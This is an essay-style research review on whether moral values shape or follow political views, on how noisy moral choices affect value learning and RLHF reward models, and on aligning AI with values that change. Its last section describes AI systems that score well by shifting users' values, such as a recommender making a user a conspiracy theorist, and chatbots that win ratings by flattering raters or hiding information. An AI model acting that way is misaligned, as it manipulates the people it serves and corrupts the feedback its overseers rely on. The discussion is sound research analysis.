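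Another obstacle is the small number of libertarians in most surveys. Iyer and colleagues note that nationally representative surveys rarely include more than 2,000 people, so if fewer than one American in ten is a libertarian, such a survey would contain at most about 200. If only 24 percent of them completed every survey over twelve years, as in the Dutch values panel, fewer than 50 would remain. With 50 people, an observed correlation of .60 between earlier and later scores would be compatible with a true value from about .39 to .75. A useful study would have to recruit libertarians deliberately and ask them about liberty as well as the standard foundations each time.

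## Whether moral profiles shape political views or follow them

Someone who stops calling himself a libertarian at 40 may have started to care less about liberty before then. Or he may change his label first and his answers to moral questions later, to suit his new politics. Surveys have found moral differences between liberals, conservatives and libertarians, but they measured morals and politics at the same time, so the differences are consistent with either order.

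Moral foundations theory holds that moral intuitions come before ideology. People differ in how strongly they react to disloyalty or disrespect, and these reactions draw them to an ideology that suits them. Benjamin Enke's *Moral Values and Voting* takes a similar approach, testing whether Americans vote for politicians whose moral values are close to their own. But the paper calls its analysis descriptive, and voters could also come to resemble the politicians they already support. The rival account holds that people adopt an ideology first and then adjust their answers to moral questions to justify it.

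Smith, Alford and colleagues argued in their study of Australian twins that if intuitions come first, moral foundations should be stable in adults. On this view, moral change should also come before political change. If politics comes first, people's moral profiles should be stable while they stay on the same political side and change after they leave it. Under both accounts, an adult who never changes sides should keep much the same moral profile, so researchers need to study people whose morals or politics change to tell the accounts apart.

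### The 2019 test

*Ideology Justifies Morality* (Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, 2019) used three sets of data to test whether moral profiles shape political views or follow them. According to Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals*, the data came from more than a thousand Americans in a national election panel, over 400 Australians, and several hundred Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. All of them answered questions about moral foundations and politics more than once.

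The researchers used cross-lagged models, as the twin study had:

later moral score = a × earlier moral score + b × earlier ideology + error

later ideology = c × earlier ideology + d × earlier moral score + error

Here a and c measure how stable each score is. If b is larger than d, knowing a person's earlier ideology improves predictions of their later morals more than knowing their earlier morals improves predictions of their later ideology. For example, among people with the same concern for authority in the first survey, the more conservative ones would tend to score higher on authority in the second.

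Hatemi and his colleagues found that earlier ideology predicted later moral foundations two or three times better than earlier moral foundations predicted later ideology. Political attitudes were also more stable than moral foundations. In their summary, the researchers claim only "some evidence" that ideology is the better predictor, and Hatemi told Penn State that prediction does not prove causation.

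Haidt raised two objections in an interview for Khazan's *What Your Politics Do to Your Morals*, an article in *The Atlantic*. He said that the Australian survey, like the twin study, had not measured moral foundations validly. He also said that outside events such as Donald Trump's election might have changed people's politics in the other data without changing their moral scores. The second objection can't apply to the election panel, which dates from 2008. An event that changed many people's politics should also have made ideology look less stable than morals, but the researchers found that ideology was more stable.

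Hatemi replied that the Australian survey used the measures recommended at the time, and that he and his colleagues had checked that these measures performed like the others. They also reported no evidence that poor measurement explained their earlier results.

### How an unreliable measure comes to look like the effect

A cross-lagged model can find that ideology drives morality even when neither influences the other. Suppose that nobody changes at all between two surveys, and that people's true moral concern and true ideology correlate at .60. The moral scale is short and has a reliability of .50, while the ideology scale is long and has a reliability of .90. With standardised scores, the model gives these weights:

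| Score to predict | Weight of earlier moral score | Weight of earlier ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Later moral score | .40 | .24 |
| Later ideology | .05 | .88 |

Ideology seems to influence morals five times as strongly as morals influence ideology because the first moral score measures a person's moral concern poorly. Knowing that the person is conservative improves the estimate of that concern, so the model gives ideology some weight. The first ideology score already measures ideology very accurately, so the moral score adds almost nothing.

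In this example, the ratio between the two cross-lagged weights equals the ratio between the two scales' shares of error, .50 ÷ .10. Reliabilities of .70 and .90 would make ideology look three times as influential, and reliabilities of .60 and .80 twice as influential. Ordinary differences in reliability could therefore produce an advantage of about "two or three times" by themselves.

Models that estimate and remove random error can only partly avoid this problem. If someone is in a stern mood on the day of the survey, all her answers about authority may rise together, and the model will count the mood as part of her real moral concern. Her politics will then help predict her return to her usual level, just as they helped correct for careless answers. The evidence on attitudes and verdicts suggests that much of the change between surveys is temporary, so this is a serious worry for moral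 scores too.

### Changes within a person

Ordinary cross-lagged models also mix lasting differences between people with changes within each person, a weakness that Replication Index's *Why Most Cross-Lagged Models Are False* (2020) traces to criticism published in 1980. If a religious upbringing has left one woman more conservative and more concerned with purity than her neighbour for life, part of that lasting difference may appear in the model as an effect of political views on moral values, or the reverse.

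A newer version gives each person their own baseline. Researchers can then test whether someone who is more conservative than usual in one survey also scores higher than usual on, say, purity in the next. Like the test for settled dispositions, this needs at least three surveys.

The choice of model affects what researchers conclude about personality and politics. PsyPost's *Openness does not predict within-person changes in political beliefs* describes a New Zealand study in which more than 17,000 people completed at least three surveys. Conservatives were on average less open to experience than liberals, which many researchers had taken as a sign that personality shapes politics. But within individuals, neither a change in openness nor a change in conservatism predicted a later change in the other.

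Other political attitudes seem to affect one another over time. PsyPost's *Longitudinal study explores how ideological views reinforce political party support* covers nine surveys of 31,537 New Zealanders. The study compared support for the two main parties with two outlooks linked to right-wing politics, authoritarianism and a preference for hierarchy between groups. According to the article's headline, party support and these outlooks influence each other. But these outlooks are closer to politics than the moral foundations are, and no comparable within-person analysis of the foundations seems to exist. Without one, the 2019 result is weak evidence that changing one's politics changes one's morals.

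### Voters and their candidates in 2016

In *Moral Leadership in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election*, Kidd and Vitriol (2021) studied a period when people's morals might have followed their politics. They asked supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton about their own moral foundations in July and October 2016. In September and October, the same people answered the moral questions as they thought one of the two candidates would. The researchers expected voters to adjust their own morals to their candidate's more than they adjusted their view of the candidate.

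The table shows the results for people's preferred candidates. All scores run from 0 to 1, so a weight of .33 means that, among people who started with equal scores themselves, those who gave a candidate the highest possible score in September ended up .33 higher than those who gave the lowest.

| Supporters and foundations | Own morals predicting change in view of candidate | View of candidate predicting change in own morals |
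|---|---|---|
| Trump, individualizing | .33 | .32 |
| Trump, binding | .45 | .33 |
| Clinton, individualizing | .41 | −.06 (not significant) |
| Clinton, binding | .23 (not significant) | .20 (not significant) |

Trump's supporters seemed both to change their own morals to match their picture of Trump and to change their picture of him to match their morals. If anything, the second effect was stronger. Clinton's supporters changed their picture of her individualizing concerns to match their own, but did not clearly change their own morals to match hers. For the binding foundations, this difference between the two groups is uncertain. Each analysis included fewer than 100 people, and the data are compatible with Clinton's supporters having followed her as much as Trump's followed him.

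One result suggests that some of this is not moral leadership. Clinton supporters who thought Trump cared a lot about the foundations also came to report more concern for them, though they had no reason to copy a man they opposed. A simpler explanation is that some people give high ratings whatever the question, and that two questions per foundation were too few for the model to fully account for this. People's own scores in July and October correlated at only .56 for the binding foundations and .46 for the individualizing ones, which is low for three months.

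### Needs that might lie behind both

Morals and politics could also go together because they share a cause. *Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition* (Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues, 2020) starts from the theory that people adopt beliefs partly to satisfy psychological needs. Someone who dislikes uncertainty or feels threatened may find tradition and authority reassuring in both morality and politics.

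The study covered 225 New York students and 249 online workers. In both groups, people with a stronger need for definite answers cared more about the binding foundations, while more empathetic people cared more about harm and fairness. The need for definite answers, enjoyment of thinking, fear of death and empathy together accounted for 21 percent of the variation in binding scores among the students, but only 8 percent among the online workers.

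Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues stress that they did not test causes, and like Hatemi, they regard moral judgements as rationalisations of political preferences. Judging by their figures, these needs don't seem to explain much of the link between morals and politics. If the need for definite answers were the only reason binding scores and conservatism go together, the correlation between them should be roughly the product of that need's correlations with each. Among the students, that product is .35 × .19, or about .07, but the actual correlation was .37. Among the online workers, it is .18 × .10, or about .02, but the actual correlation was .48. Other needs may matter more, but fear of death was almost unrelated to conservatism in both groups.

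People's answers to moral questions sometimes shift when they feel threatened. Strupp-Levitsky and colleagues cite surveys from just before and after the London bombings of July 2005, in which people surveyed after the attacks supported loyalty more and fairness less. If such shifts lasted, a threat could change both a person's morals and their politics without either causing the other.

### Experiments on political cues and moral judgements

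Experiments can show whether politics affects moral answers, because researchers decide who sees a political message. Kidd and Vitriol describe an experiment by Ciuk in which partisan or ideological cues changed people's endorsement of particular moral foundations. In two experiments reported in *Reconsidering the link between self-reported personality traits and political preferences*, a subtle reminder of politics at the start of a survey also brought people's descriptions of their own personality traits more in line with the political preferences they had given earlier.

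YourMorals asks people about their politics before it measures their moral profiles. This reminder might make liberals and conservatives give answers more typical of their political group. But a change in answers during one survey is no evidence that their values have changed, and it could disappear by the next day.

Liberals and conservatives also differ less when they judge particular acts than when they rate principles. In 2022 researchers showed 1,598 Britons and 2,375 Americans pairs of wrongs, such as lying about days off work and leaving a dog out in the rain to punish it, and asked which was worse. Strong liberals and strong conservatives differed in the direction the theory predicts on care, authority and loyalty, but they ranked the 74 wrongs in much the same order. When another 2,321 Americans compared statements from the MFQ, people with different politics agreed much less.

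That result fits the view that people share many moral reactions but describe their principles in ways that suit their politics. It doesn't settle the matter, because the descriptions of wrongs were written to avoid political content, while some MFQ statements concern what governments should do, and people with different politics are bound to disagree more about those. American voters' reactions to immoral politicians also depend more on the politician's party than on which foundation the behaviour violates, so people can apply their principles selectively without changing them.

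### How stable political views are

Satherley, Osborne and Sibley, in *Stability and change in New Zealanders’ political party support*, followed thousands of adults who rated their support for four parties in 2012, 2014 and 2017. Stability ranged from .58 to .84 over two years, depending on the party, and from .51 to .77 over five. Support was more stable among people who considered their political beliefs an important part of who they were.

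Few voters switched between the two main parties, National on the centre-right and Labour on the centre-left. The probability of switching from one to the other was .04 to .07 at the 2014 election and .04 to .12 in 2017. Satherley and colleagues also describe a German panel from 1984 to 2001, in which only about 24 percent of people identified with the same party every time. Most of the others alternated between identifying with one party and with none, and rarely adopted a different party.

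Moral foundations may be about as stable as party support when measured with a better questionnaire than the Australian twins had. Rehren found correlations of about .7 for MFQ statements over two and a half years, well within the two-year range for party support in New Zealand. The comparison is rough, because Rehren's sample was small and the New Zealanders answered only one question about each party, which adds error. Still, it casts doubt on the claim that political views are much more stable than morals.

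In *Do People Really Become More Conservative as They Age?*, Peterson, Smith and Hibbing (2020) used an American panel that followed high-school students from 1965 into middle age. The participants' political attitudes were very stable, but among those who did change, liberals were more likely to become conservative than conservatives were to become liberal. This fits the higher binding scores of older adults, but it doesn't establish whether morals or politics changed first.

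### When someone changes sides

Suppose a woman votes Labour at 40 and National at 45. If moral intuitions shape political views, her concern for loyalty and authority should have risen before she switched. If political views shape moral intuitions, it should rise afterwards, as she gets used to defending her new side. It might also not change at all. She may have switched because she was tired of paying high taxes, a motive Hatemi mentions to Khazan, or because Labour's positions had moved away from hers.

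A study that measured people's moral profiles before and after they switched political sides could test this directly, but there doesn't seem to be one. Kidd and Vitriol come close, but they followed supporters of each candidate through a campaign, not people who switched sides.

Such a study could be done with about 1,000 major-party voters. If 7 percent of them switched parties between two elections, the sample would include 70 switchers. With a correlation of .70 between the two moral scores, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average shift of about 0.26 standard deviations towards the new side. That is about a third of the gap between left and right on authority outside the United States, which is about 0.8 standard deviations. Researchers would need several surveys before and after the switch to find out whether morals or politics changed first.

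For now, there is little reason to assume that a person who changes political sides has acquired a new moral profile or soon will. Outside the United States, the scores of people on the left and right overlap by 69 to 88 percent, depending on the moral foundation. Many people could therefore switch sides, keep the same scores, and still be fairly typical of the side they joined.

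## What changing answers do to models trained on them

People can keep the same values and politics and still answer a moral question differently from one week to the next. This matters for value learning, which uses people's choices, ratings or statements to infer what an AI system should aim at. A hospital might want software that ranks transplant patients as the local community would, and AI companies train chatbots on people's preferences between pairs of answers. In both cases, the system may learn a passing mood along with people's lasting values.

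### How a model learns from choices

Few people can say exactly how much a year of life should count against a year of waiting. Researchers therefore usually ask people to choose between two options and work out the weights afterwards. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that a person gives each option a score and tends to pick the one with the higher score. For two patients who need the same kidney, the scores depend on each patient's features and the weight the person gives to each feature:

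ln(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = sum over all features of weight × (A's value − B's value)

Suppose a man's weights are 0.10 for each year of life gained and 0.30 for each child who depends on the patient. Patient A would gain 20 years and has no children, while patient B would gain 10 years and has two. A's 10 extra years count for 1.0 and B's two children count for 0.6, so A leads by 0.4, and the man will choose A about 60 percent of the time. Researchers know only the choices, so they look for the weights that make those choices most likely.

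Companies train chatbots in a similar way, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The formula is the same, except that the reward model scores a whole answer instead of adding up a few listed features:

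chance of preferring answer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The formula allows for a person's answers to vary, but one answer to each pair can't show how much they vary. If the man chooses B, he may care more about children than the model assumed, or this may be one of the four times in ten when he picks B anyway. Developers still tend to ask only once. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

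### Sixty pairs of kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked members of the public to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in up to five sessions (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025). Eight features described each patient: dependent children, years of life to be gained, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Doctors or real patients might choose differently, or more consistently, than people with no stake in the outcome.

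Each session contained 60 pairs. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. In two of the six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the other four, the same number of features favoured each patient.

Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only those 404. The sessions were spread over up to two weeks. People who keep coming back are probably more careful than those who drop out, so the public's answers may be less stable than theirs.

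The first measure is response stability, which the researchers calculated for each person and each repeated pair:

response stability = times the person chose their usual patient ÷ times the pair appeared

Someone who always picks the same patient scores 1, and someone who picks each patient equally often scores 0.5. On average, people went against their usual choice 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on harder pairs.

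If people depart from their usual choice 20 percent of the time, two answers from the same person will disagree 20 to 32 percent of the time on average, depending on how the departures are distributed across people. That is more than the 14 percent who reversed their verdict on the average sacrificial dilemma after a week. The measure also overstates the consistency of people who choose at random, because they will usually pick one patient more often than the other by chance. Someone who tossed a coin each time for a pair that appeared six times would score about .66 on average.

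The second measure, model stability, draws on all the choices in a session. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two sessions' models agree on 85 percent of the pairs, and chance alone would produce 50 percent, model stability is .35 ÷ .50, or .70.

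A person's session models agreed less when more time had passed between sessions, but the correlation was only −0.12. (The article mistakenly calls it positive at one point.) Elapsed time explains less than 2 percent of the variation in agreement. Even this weak correlation might not reflect changing values, because people who leave longer gaps between sessions may also be less careful.

### How a consistent person can look inconsistent

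An earlier and smaller study shows how much session models can disagree when nobody has changed. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) invited people to ten sessions over two weeks and analysed 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. People made their usual choice about 99 percent of the time on easy pairs, and 86 to 90 percent of the time on the pairs that divided participants most. Only 5 of the 52 people in the larger experiment made the same choice every time on every repeated pair.

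The researchers also simulated a person who always follows the same rule. In the larger experiment, this person gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, then broke ties by the number of elderly dependents, and so on down a fixed list. Models fitted to different sessions of these choices agreed only 89 percent of the time, because 60 choices are too few to recover the rule exactly. Models fitted to different sessions from the same real person agreed 80 percent of the time, and models of two different people agreed 73 percent of the time. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same real person could therefore arise even if that person followed a fixed rule.

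Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80 and 89 percent as evidence that people change how they decide. But the imaginary person never departs from the rule, and someone with constant weights who wavers on close decisions would also fall below 89 percent. A fairer comparison would make the imaginary person depart from the rule as often as real people depart from their usual choices.

A person can also seem to change when a model is too simple for the way they decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Some of them cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Suppose a woman with this view mostly sees patients with no children or one child in her first session. A model that gives every child the same weight will set that weight high. If her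 next session mostly compares patients with two children and patients with four, the model will give children almost no weight, even though her rule hasn't changed.

### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues divided their 404 participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
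| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Narrowed down in the same way, but used more features at the start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, with weights that shifted a great deal |

The sizes of the groups show that people who are unstable on one measure tend to be unstable on the other (the correlation between the measures was .65). They don't show how common instability is, because dividing people at the median guarantees that about half count as unstable on each measure.

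The shifting weights in the last group are hard to interpret. The researchers' measure adds up the changes from each session to the next, so it can only rise. Random wavering would also make the estimated weights change between sessions, even if the person's real priorities stayed the same.

### How much worse the predictions become

The researchers then tested how well different models could predict choices left out of their training data. One was a small neural network trained on 80 percent of a single person's choices. It made 16 more wrong predictions per 100 for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both.

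Another was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which the researchers trained further on half of everybody's choices pooled together. For this model, the difference between the two groups was only 0.05. GPT-2 made more errors than the personal networks in all four groups, so the smaller difference doesn't mean that it handled instability better. A pooled model misses individual differences, so GPT-2 probably lost accuracy even for people who always answered consistently.

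If people's priorities were drifting, a model should also get worse as its training data age. Keswani and colleagues trained personal networks on single sessions and tested them on later ones. In the least stable group, errors increased with the number of choices since training for three of the four training sessions, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance for the other.

But the increase was small compared with the initial errors. For networks trained on the first session, the researchers used a regression to estimate an initial error rate of about .24 in the least stable group and .14 in the most stable. In the least stable group, a tenfold increase in the number of choices since training added at most about .03 to the error rate. Most of the difference between the groups therefore came from some people being hard to predict at any time, and only a small part came from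 people becoming harder to predict.

### The noise limit on prediction

Some of these errors are unavoidable. Suppose someone sees the same pair ten times and picks patient A eight times. A model given only the pair does best by always predicting A, and it will still be wrong twice. No model can exceed 80 percent accuracy on that pair without further information, such as the person's mood that day. More training data would make the estimate of that 80 percent more precise but wouldn't raise the limit.

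The accuracy limit for a set of pairs is the average of the limits for the individual pairs. If a person makes the usual choice 99 percent of the time on 40 easy pairs and 80 percent of the time on 20 hard ones, the best possible accuracy is about 93 percent. A person who wavers more has a lower limit, so the least stable group would have had a higher error rate even with a perfect model.

A good model can therefore get a low score. In the ten-choice example, a model that always predicts A has learned the person's usual preference, but it is marked wrong a fifth of the time. To judge how good a model is, researchers need to know how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again.

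The same limit applies to larger models. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, later revised with newer models) used two-hour interviews and a series of surveys with 1,052 American adults. When the participants answered the survey questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answers to General Social Survey questions 79.5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a leading language model of 2026, predicted their original answers with 72.8 percent accuracy from their interviews and their answers to other questions. A smaller model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2 percent. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 59.3 percent.

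The models probably have more room to improve than their distance from 79.5 percent suggests, because two answers can disagree when either one is unusual. In the ten-choice example, a model could predict each answer with 80 percent accuracy, but two randomly chosen answers would agree only 68 percent of the time (.80 × .80 + .20 × .20). If all the survey questions had two options and people were equally consistent on each, self-agreement of 79.5 percent would imply that a model could reach about 88 percent accuracy. This is only a rough guide, since many of the questions have more options.

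### Why a changed choice doesn't explain itself

Suppose a man's choices in the first session depend on years of life, children and time on the waiting list, but by the fourth session they depend on years of life alone. He may have concluded that only years of life should count. He may still believe that all three matter but, because he is tired, use only the most important one as a shortcut. Or he may have stopped reading the other lines on the screen. Each explanation predicts the same choices, so training a model on those choices can't show which explanation is right.

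Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise because it follows a pattern. People changed their answers more often when they found a pair difficult, considered more features, or took longer to answer. But random noise would also produce more changes on difficult pairs, as it does in closely balanced dilemmas, so the link with difficulty fits settled priorities as well as changing ones.

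Response times are some evidence that haste isn't the main cause. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger experiment, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. On one pair, they took an average of 13.7 seconds for these answers and 9.1 seconds for their usual choice. Haste may still matter for some people. Among Keswani and colleagues' participants with unstable answers, those whose session models were also unstable decided faster than those whose models were stable.

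People's own accounts can help identify simplification. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The two groups with stable answers relied on few features in their choices but tended to say that more had mattered. This suggests that at least some of them were taking a shortcut and still cared about the other features. However, the difference between the groups was only borderline significant, and people may be poor judges of how they decide.

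In the interviews, four of the 20 people changed their view about whether a feature mattered while explaining their reasons. One had said that working hours after the transplant shouldn't count, but then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six of the 20 lacked confidence in their decisions, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds. A weakness of interviews is that asking for reasons can cause the change that the interviewer then records.

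People can also make the same choice for different reasons. Some interviewees favoured patients who had waited longer because those patients' need was more urgent, some because the patients had suffered longer on dialysis, and others because they thought it was fair. A new treatment that made dialysis painless might change the second group's choices but not the third's. A model that had learned only a weight for waiting time would predict the same response from both groups.

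The cause of a change also affects how researchers should treat the data. Averaging a person's answers over several sessions reduces random wavering but blurs a real change of mind. Giving more weight to recent answers shows a real change more clearly but leaves in more of the wavering. With three or more sessions, researchers could apply the test for settled dispositions to the repeated pairs to find out how much of the change is temporary. The test would not distinguish a lasting change of mind from a lasting shortcut.

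### Repeat ratings of chatbot answers

A few studies from 2026 have asked people to judge the same language-model output twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on stored information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

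They preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of cases. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, the overall figure could plausibly be between 57 and 79 percent, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

The researchers then trained and tested their reward model on only the clear preferences. This removes a lot of noise, but it also removes the close calls, where answers are least reliable. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls reveal the most about where a person draws the line between two options.

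People seem steadier when the question is closer to a matter of fact. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), reviewers gave AI answers the same rating 82 percent of the time, but on only five repeated questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Agreement within one point is a much looser standard than choosing the same answer, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

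Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets. In the first, a set of people's ratings of chatbot answers, they found 683 cases where the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20 percent of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

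The researchers then classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real preference. These 44 cases can't show how common the problem is, because they were selected for being inconsistent. The classification also relied partly on the topic, since the scores alone would not have separated a missing preference from one formed on the spot. The researchers attributed an inconsistent rating of a greeting to the lack of a preference, but usually attributed an inconsistent rating on a controversial question to a preference formed on the spot.

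Pooling ratings from many people reduces the effect of random wavering, but it doesn't correct the result if inconsistent people tend to rate higher or lower than others. In the second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. The less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests.

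The rating scale may explain some of this link. A person who rates almost every request close to 100 will look both strict and consistent, because their ratings can't differ much. Removing inconsistent people could therefore favour those who use the top of the scale, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that this filtering produces better reward models.

### From two weeks to twenty years

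None of these studies lasted longer than about two weeks, so they can't show how quickly a model of someone's values goes out of date over a lifetime. The week-to-week wavering on any one choice could easily hide a drift as slow as the one in the long panel studies.

Suppose a woman's preference for one patient over another falls from 1.4 points at 25 to 1.0 at 45. Her chance of choosing that patient falls from 80 to 73 percent. Researchers would need more than 500 independent answers from her at each age to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference from this pair alone. A practical study would have to combine many different pairs and repeat some within days at both ages to separate her ordinary wavering from any lasting change.

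## Whose values, and from when, a system should learn

A model that learned a woman's values perfectly when she was 25 could still serve her badly at 45 if she had come to care more about tradition and less about novelty. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates three problems: deciding what a system should aim at, finding out what people want, and coping with an aim that changes. Asking people the same questions again, as the kidney studies did, helps mainly with the second. Even with perfect data, developers would have to choose which people to learn from and at what point in their lives.

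### When a system can change the person it serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out a framework for the first choice. Developers usually assume a single fixed reward function, a rule that scores every action in every situation. In this framework, the scores depend on the person's "cognitive state", which covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions at the time. The system's actions can change that state as well as the outside world. The total score of a plan is then:

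score of a plan = sum over all periods of R(situation, action; cognitive state used for scoring)

The formula does not specify whose cognitive state to use for scoring. Suppose a young woman who values novelty asks an AI assistant to plan her next two years. She could travel for both years, which would not change her values. She could also move back to her home town, either gradually over the first year or at once. Either way, she would care more about tradition by the second year. The table gives invented scores out of 10. Her final values are those she would hold at the end of each plan.

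| Plan | Year 1, by initial values | Year 2, by initial values | Year 1, by final values | Year 2, by final values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Move home gradually | 4 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Move home at once | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If the assistant follows her initial values throughout, it recommends travel, which scores 12, while the other two options score 7 and 1. If it follows her current values, it scores the first year by her initial values and the second by her final ones. The gradual move then scores highest, with 14, compared with 12 for travel and 10 for moving at once. Moving home at once is best by her final values, with a score of 18, compared with 15 and 12 for the other two options.

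The gradual move scores best on current values only because it changes her. By her standards at the time, her first year is worse than it would have been if she had travelled, but her second more than makes up for it because she has become easier to please. Following her final values makes this problem worse, because her initial objections no longer count at all.

Moving home is fairly harmless, but the same arithmetic applies to worse changes. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see more of them if he came to believe them. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one. Over three or more rounds, a system that follows his current values scores highest by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. The researchers prove a general version for cases with two cognitive states and a change that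 the system can't reverse. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if it can keep the person more satisfied on average afterward than before.

Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent this. A recommender system that optimizes only for the next click may recommend clickbait, because users lose trust later.

Following initial values also has faults. If Bob already believed conspiracy theories when the system learned his values, it would keep feeding them to him and would draw him back if he began to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. A system that follows initial values can also be rewarded for changing someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate living as one. A system that follows his initial ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him from leaving that life.

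These rules resemble ones already in use. Recommender systems that maximise total engagement come closest to following current values, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback comes closest to following final values, because people rate an answer after reading it. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

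Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules and find that each either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. Their most cautious proposal lets a system act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. If the young woman would have travelled anyway, her initial values rule out both moves home. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that under this rule the system would often do nothing. They argue that influence is unavoidable and that developers should set limits on it instead.

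### Tiredness or a change of mind

Suppose a man who helps train kidney-allocation software stops considering whether patients have children. He may be tired, or he may have decided on reflection that parents deserve no priority. A good rule for learning his values would ignore the change if it came from tiredness and follow it if he had changed his mind.

The argument for following current values is that the person living through a moment is the right judge of it. In the man's case, the software would immediately drop children from its calculations, whichever explanation was true. If he had changed his mind, it would adapt quickly, but if he was only tired, it would base decisions about patients on his tiredness.

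Giving recent choices more weight is a compromise. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people whose AI assistants keep a running estimate of their values:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × the person's current values

The learning rate λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest evidence counts. No fixed rate works well both when the man is tired for one session and when he has really changed his mind. Suppose he gave each child a weight of 0.30 and now gives none. With λ at 0.1, one session when he is tired lowers the estimate only to 0.27, but five sessions after a real change of mind it is still about 0.18. With λ at 0.5, five sessions lower it to about 0.01, but a single session when he is tired halves it.

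Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless favour systems that adapt quickly, because in their simulations slow ones hold people back. The world changes steadily, people adjust their values to it, and each assistant pulls its user towards its estimate of their past values. For one person without social contacts, the lag is:

lag behind the world = drift per step × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull and w is how fast the person adjusts. With the default settings (α and λ both 0.1, w 0.05), the person ends up 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the pull. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the lag to 24 steps.

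These figures follow from assumptions, not from data about people. The model assumes that assistants pull users towards their past and that each environment has a best set of values. It also assumes that the assistant sees a person's values directly. Faster learning therefore has no drawback in the model, but it would with real answers, some of which are tired or careless.

Tomašev and colleagues also cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a rational choice should weigh the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. On that view, what a person values on one tired evening would count for very little. But someone would have to choose the weights, and depending on that choice, a change of mind late in life might count for little too.

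Another position is that systems should follow what people would endorse on reflection. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should aim at roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) argues more modestly for following long-term values over short-term choices. Its example is an employee who values honesty but temporarily withholds information from a client because her manager tells her to. An assistant shouldn't conclude that she has stopped caring about honesty.

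This position handles the man's case best in principle, since he would reject his tired choices once rested and stand by his considered ones. But it is hard to find out what he would endorse, because asking people about their views can change them. In the kidney interviews, explaining their reasons led some people to change their view.

Kanwal and Tran would limit how dissatisfied people may be when they look back from the values they end up with. But the woman who moved home at once would look back with complete approval, because the move had given her the values she judged it by. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits, including on manipulation and on conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper commitments. Someone would still have to decide how strict each limit should be.

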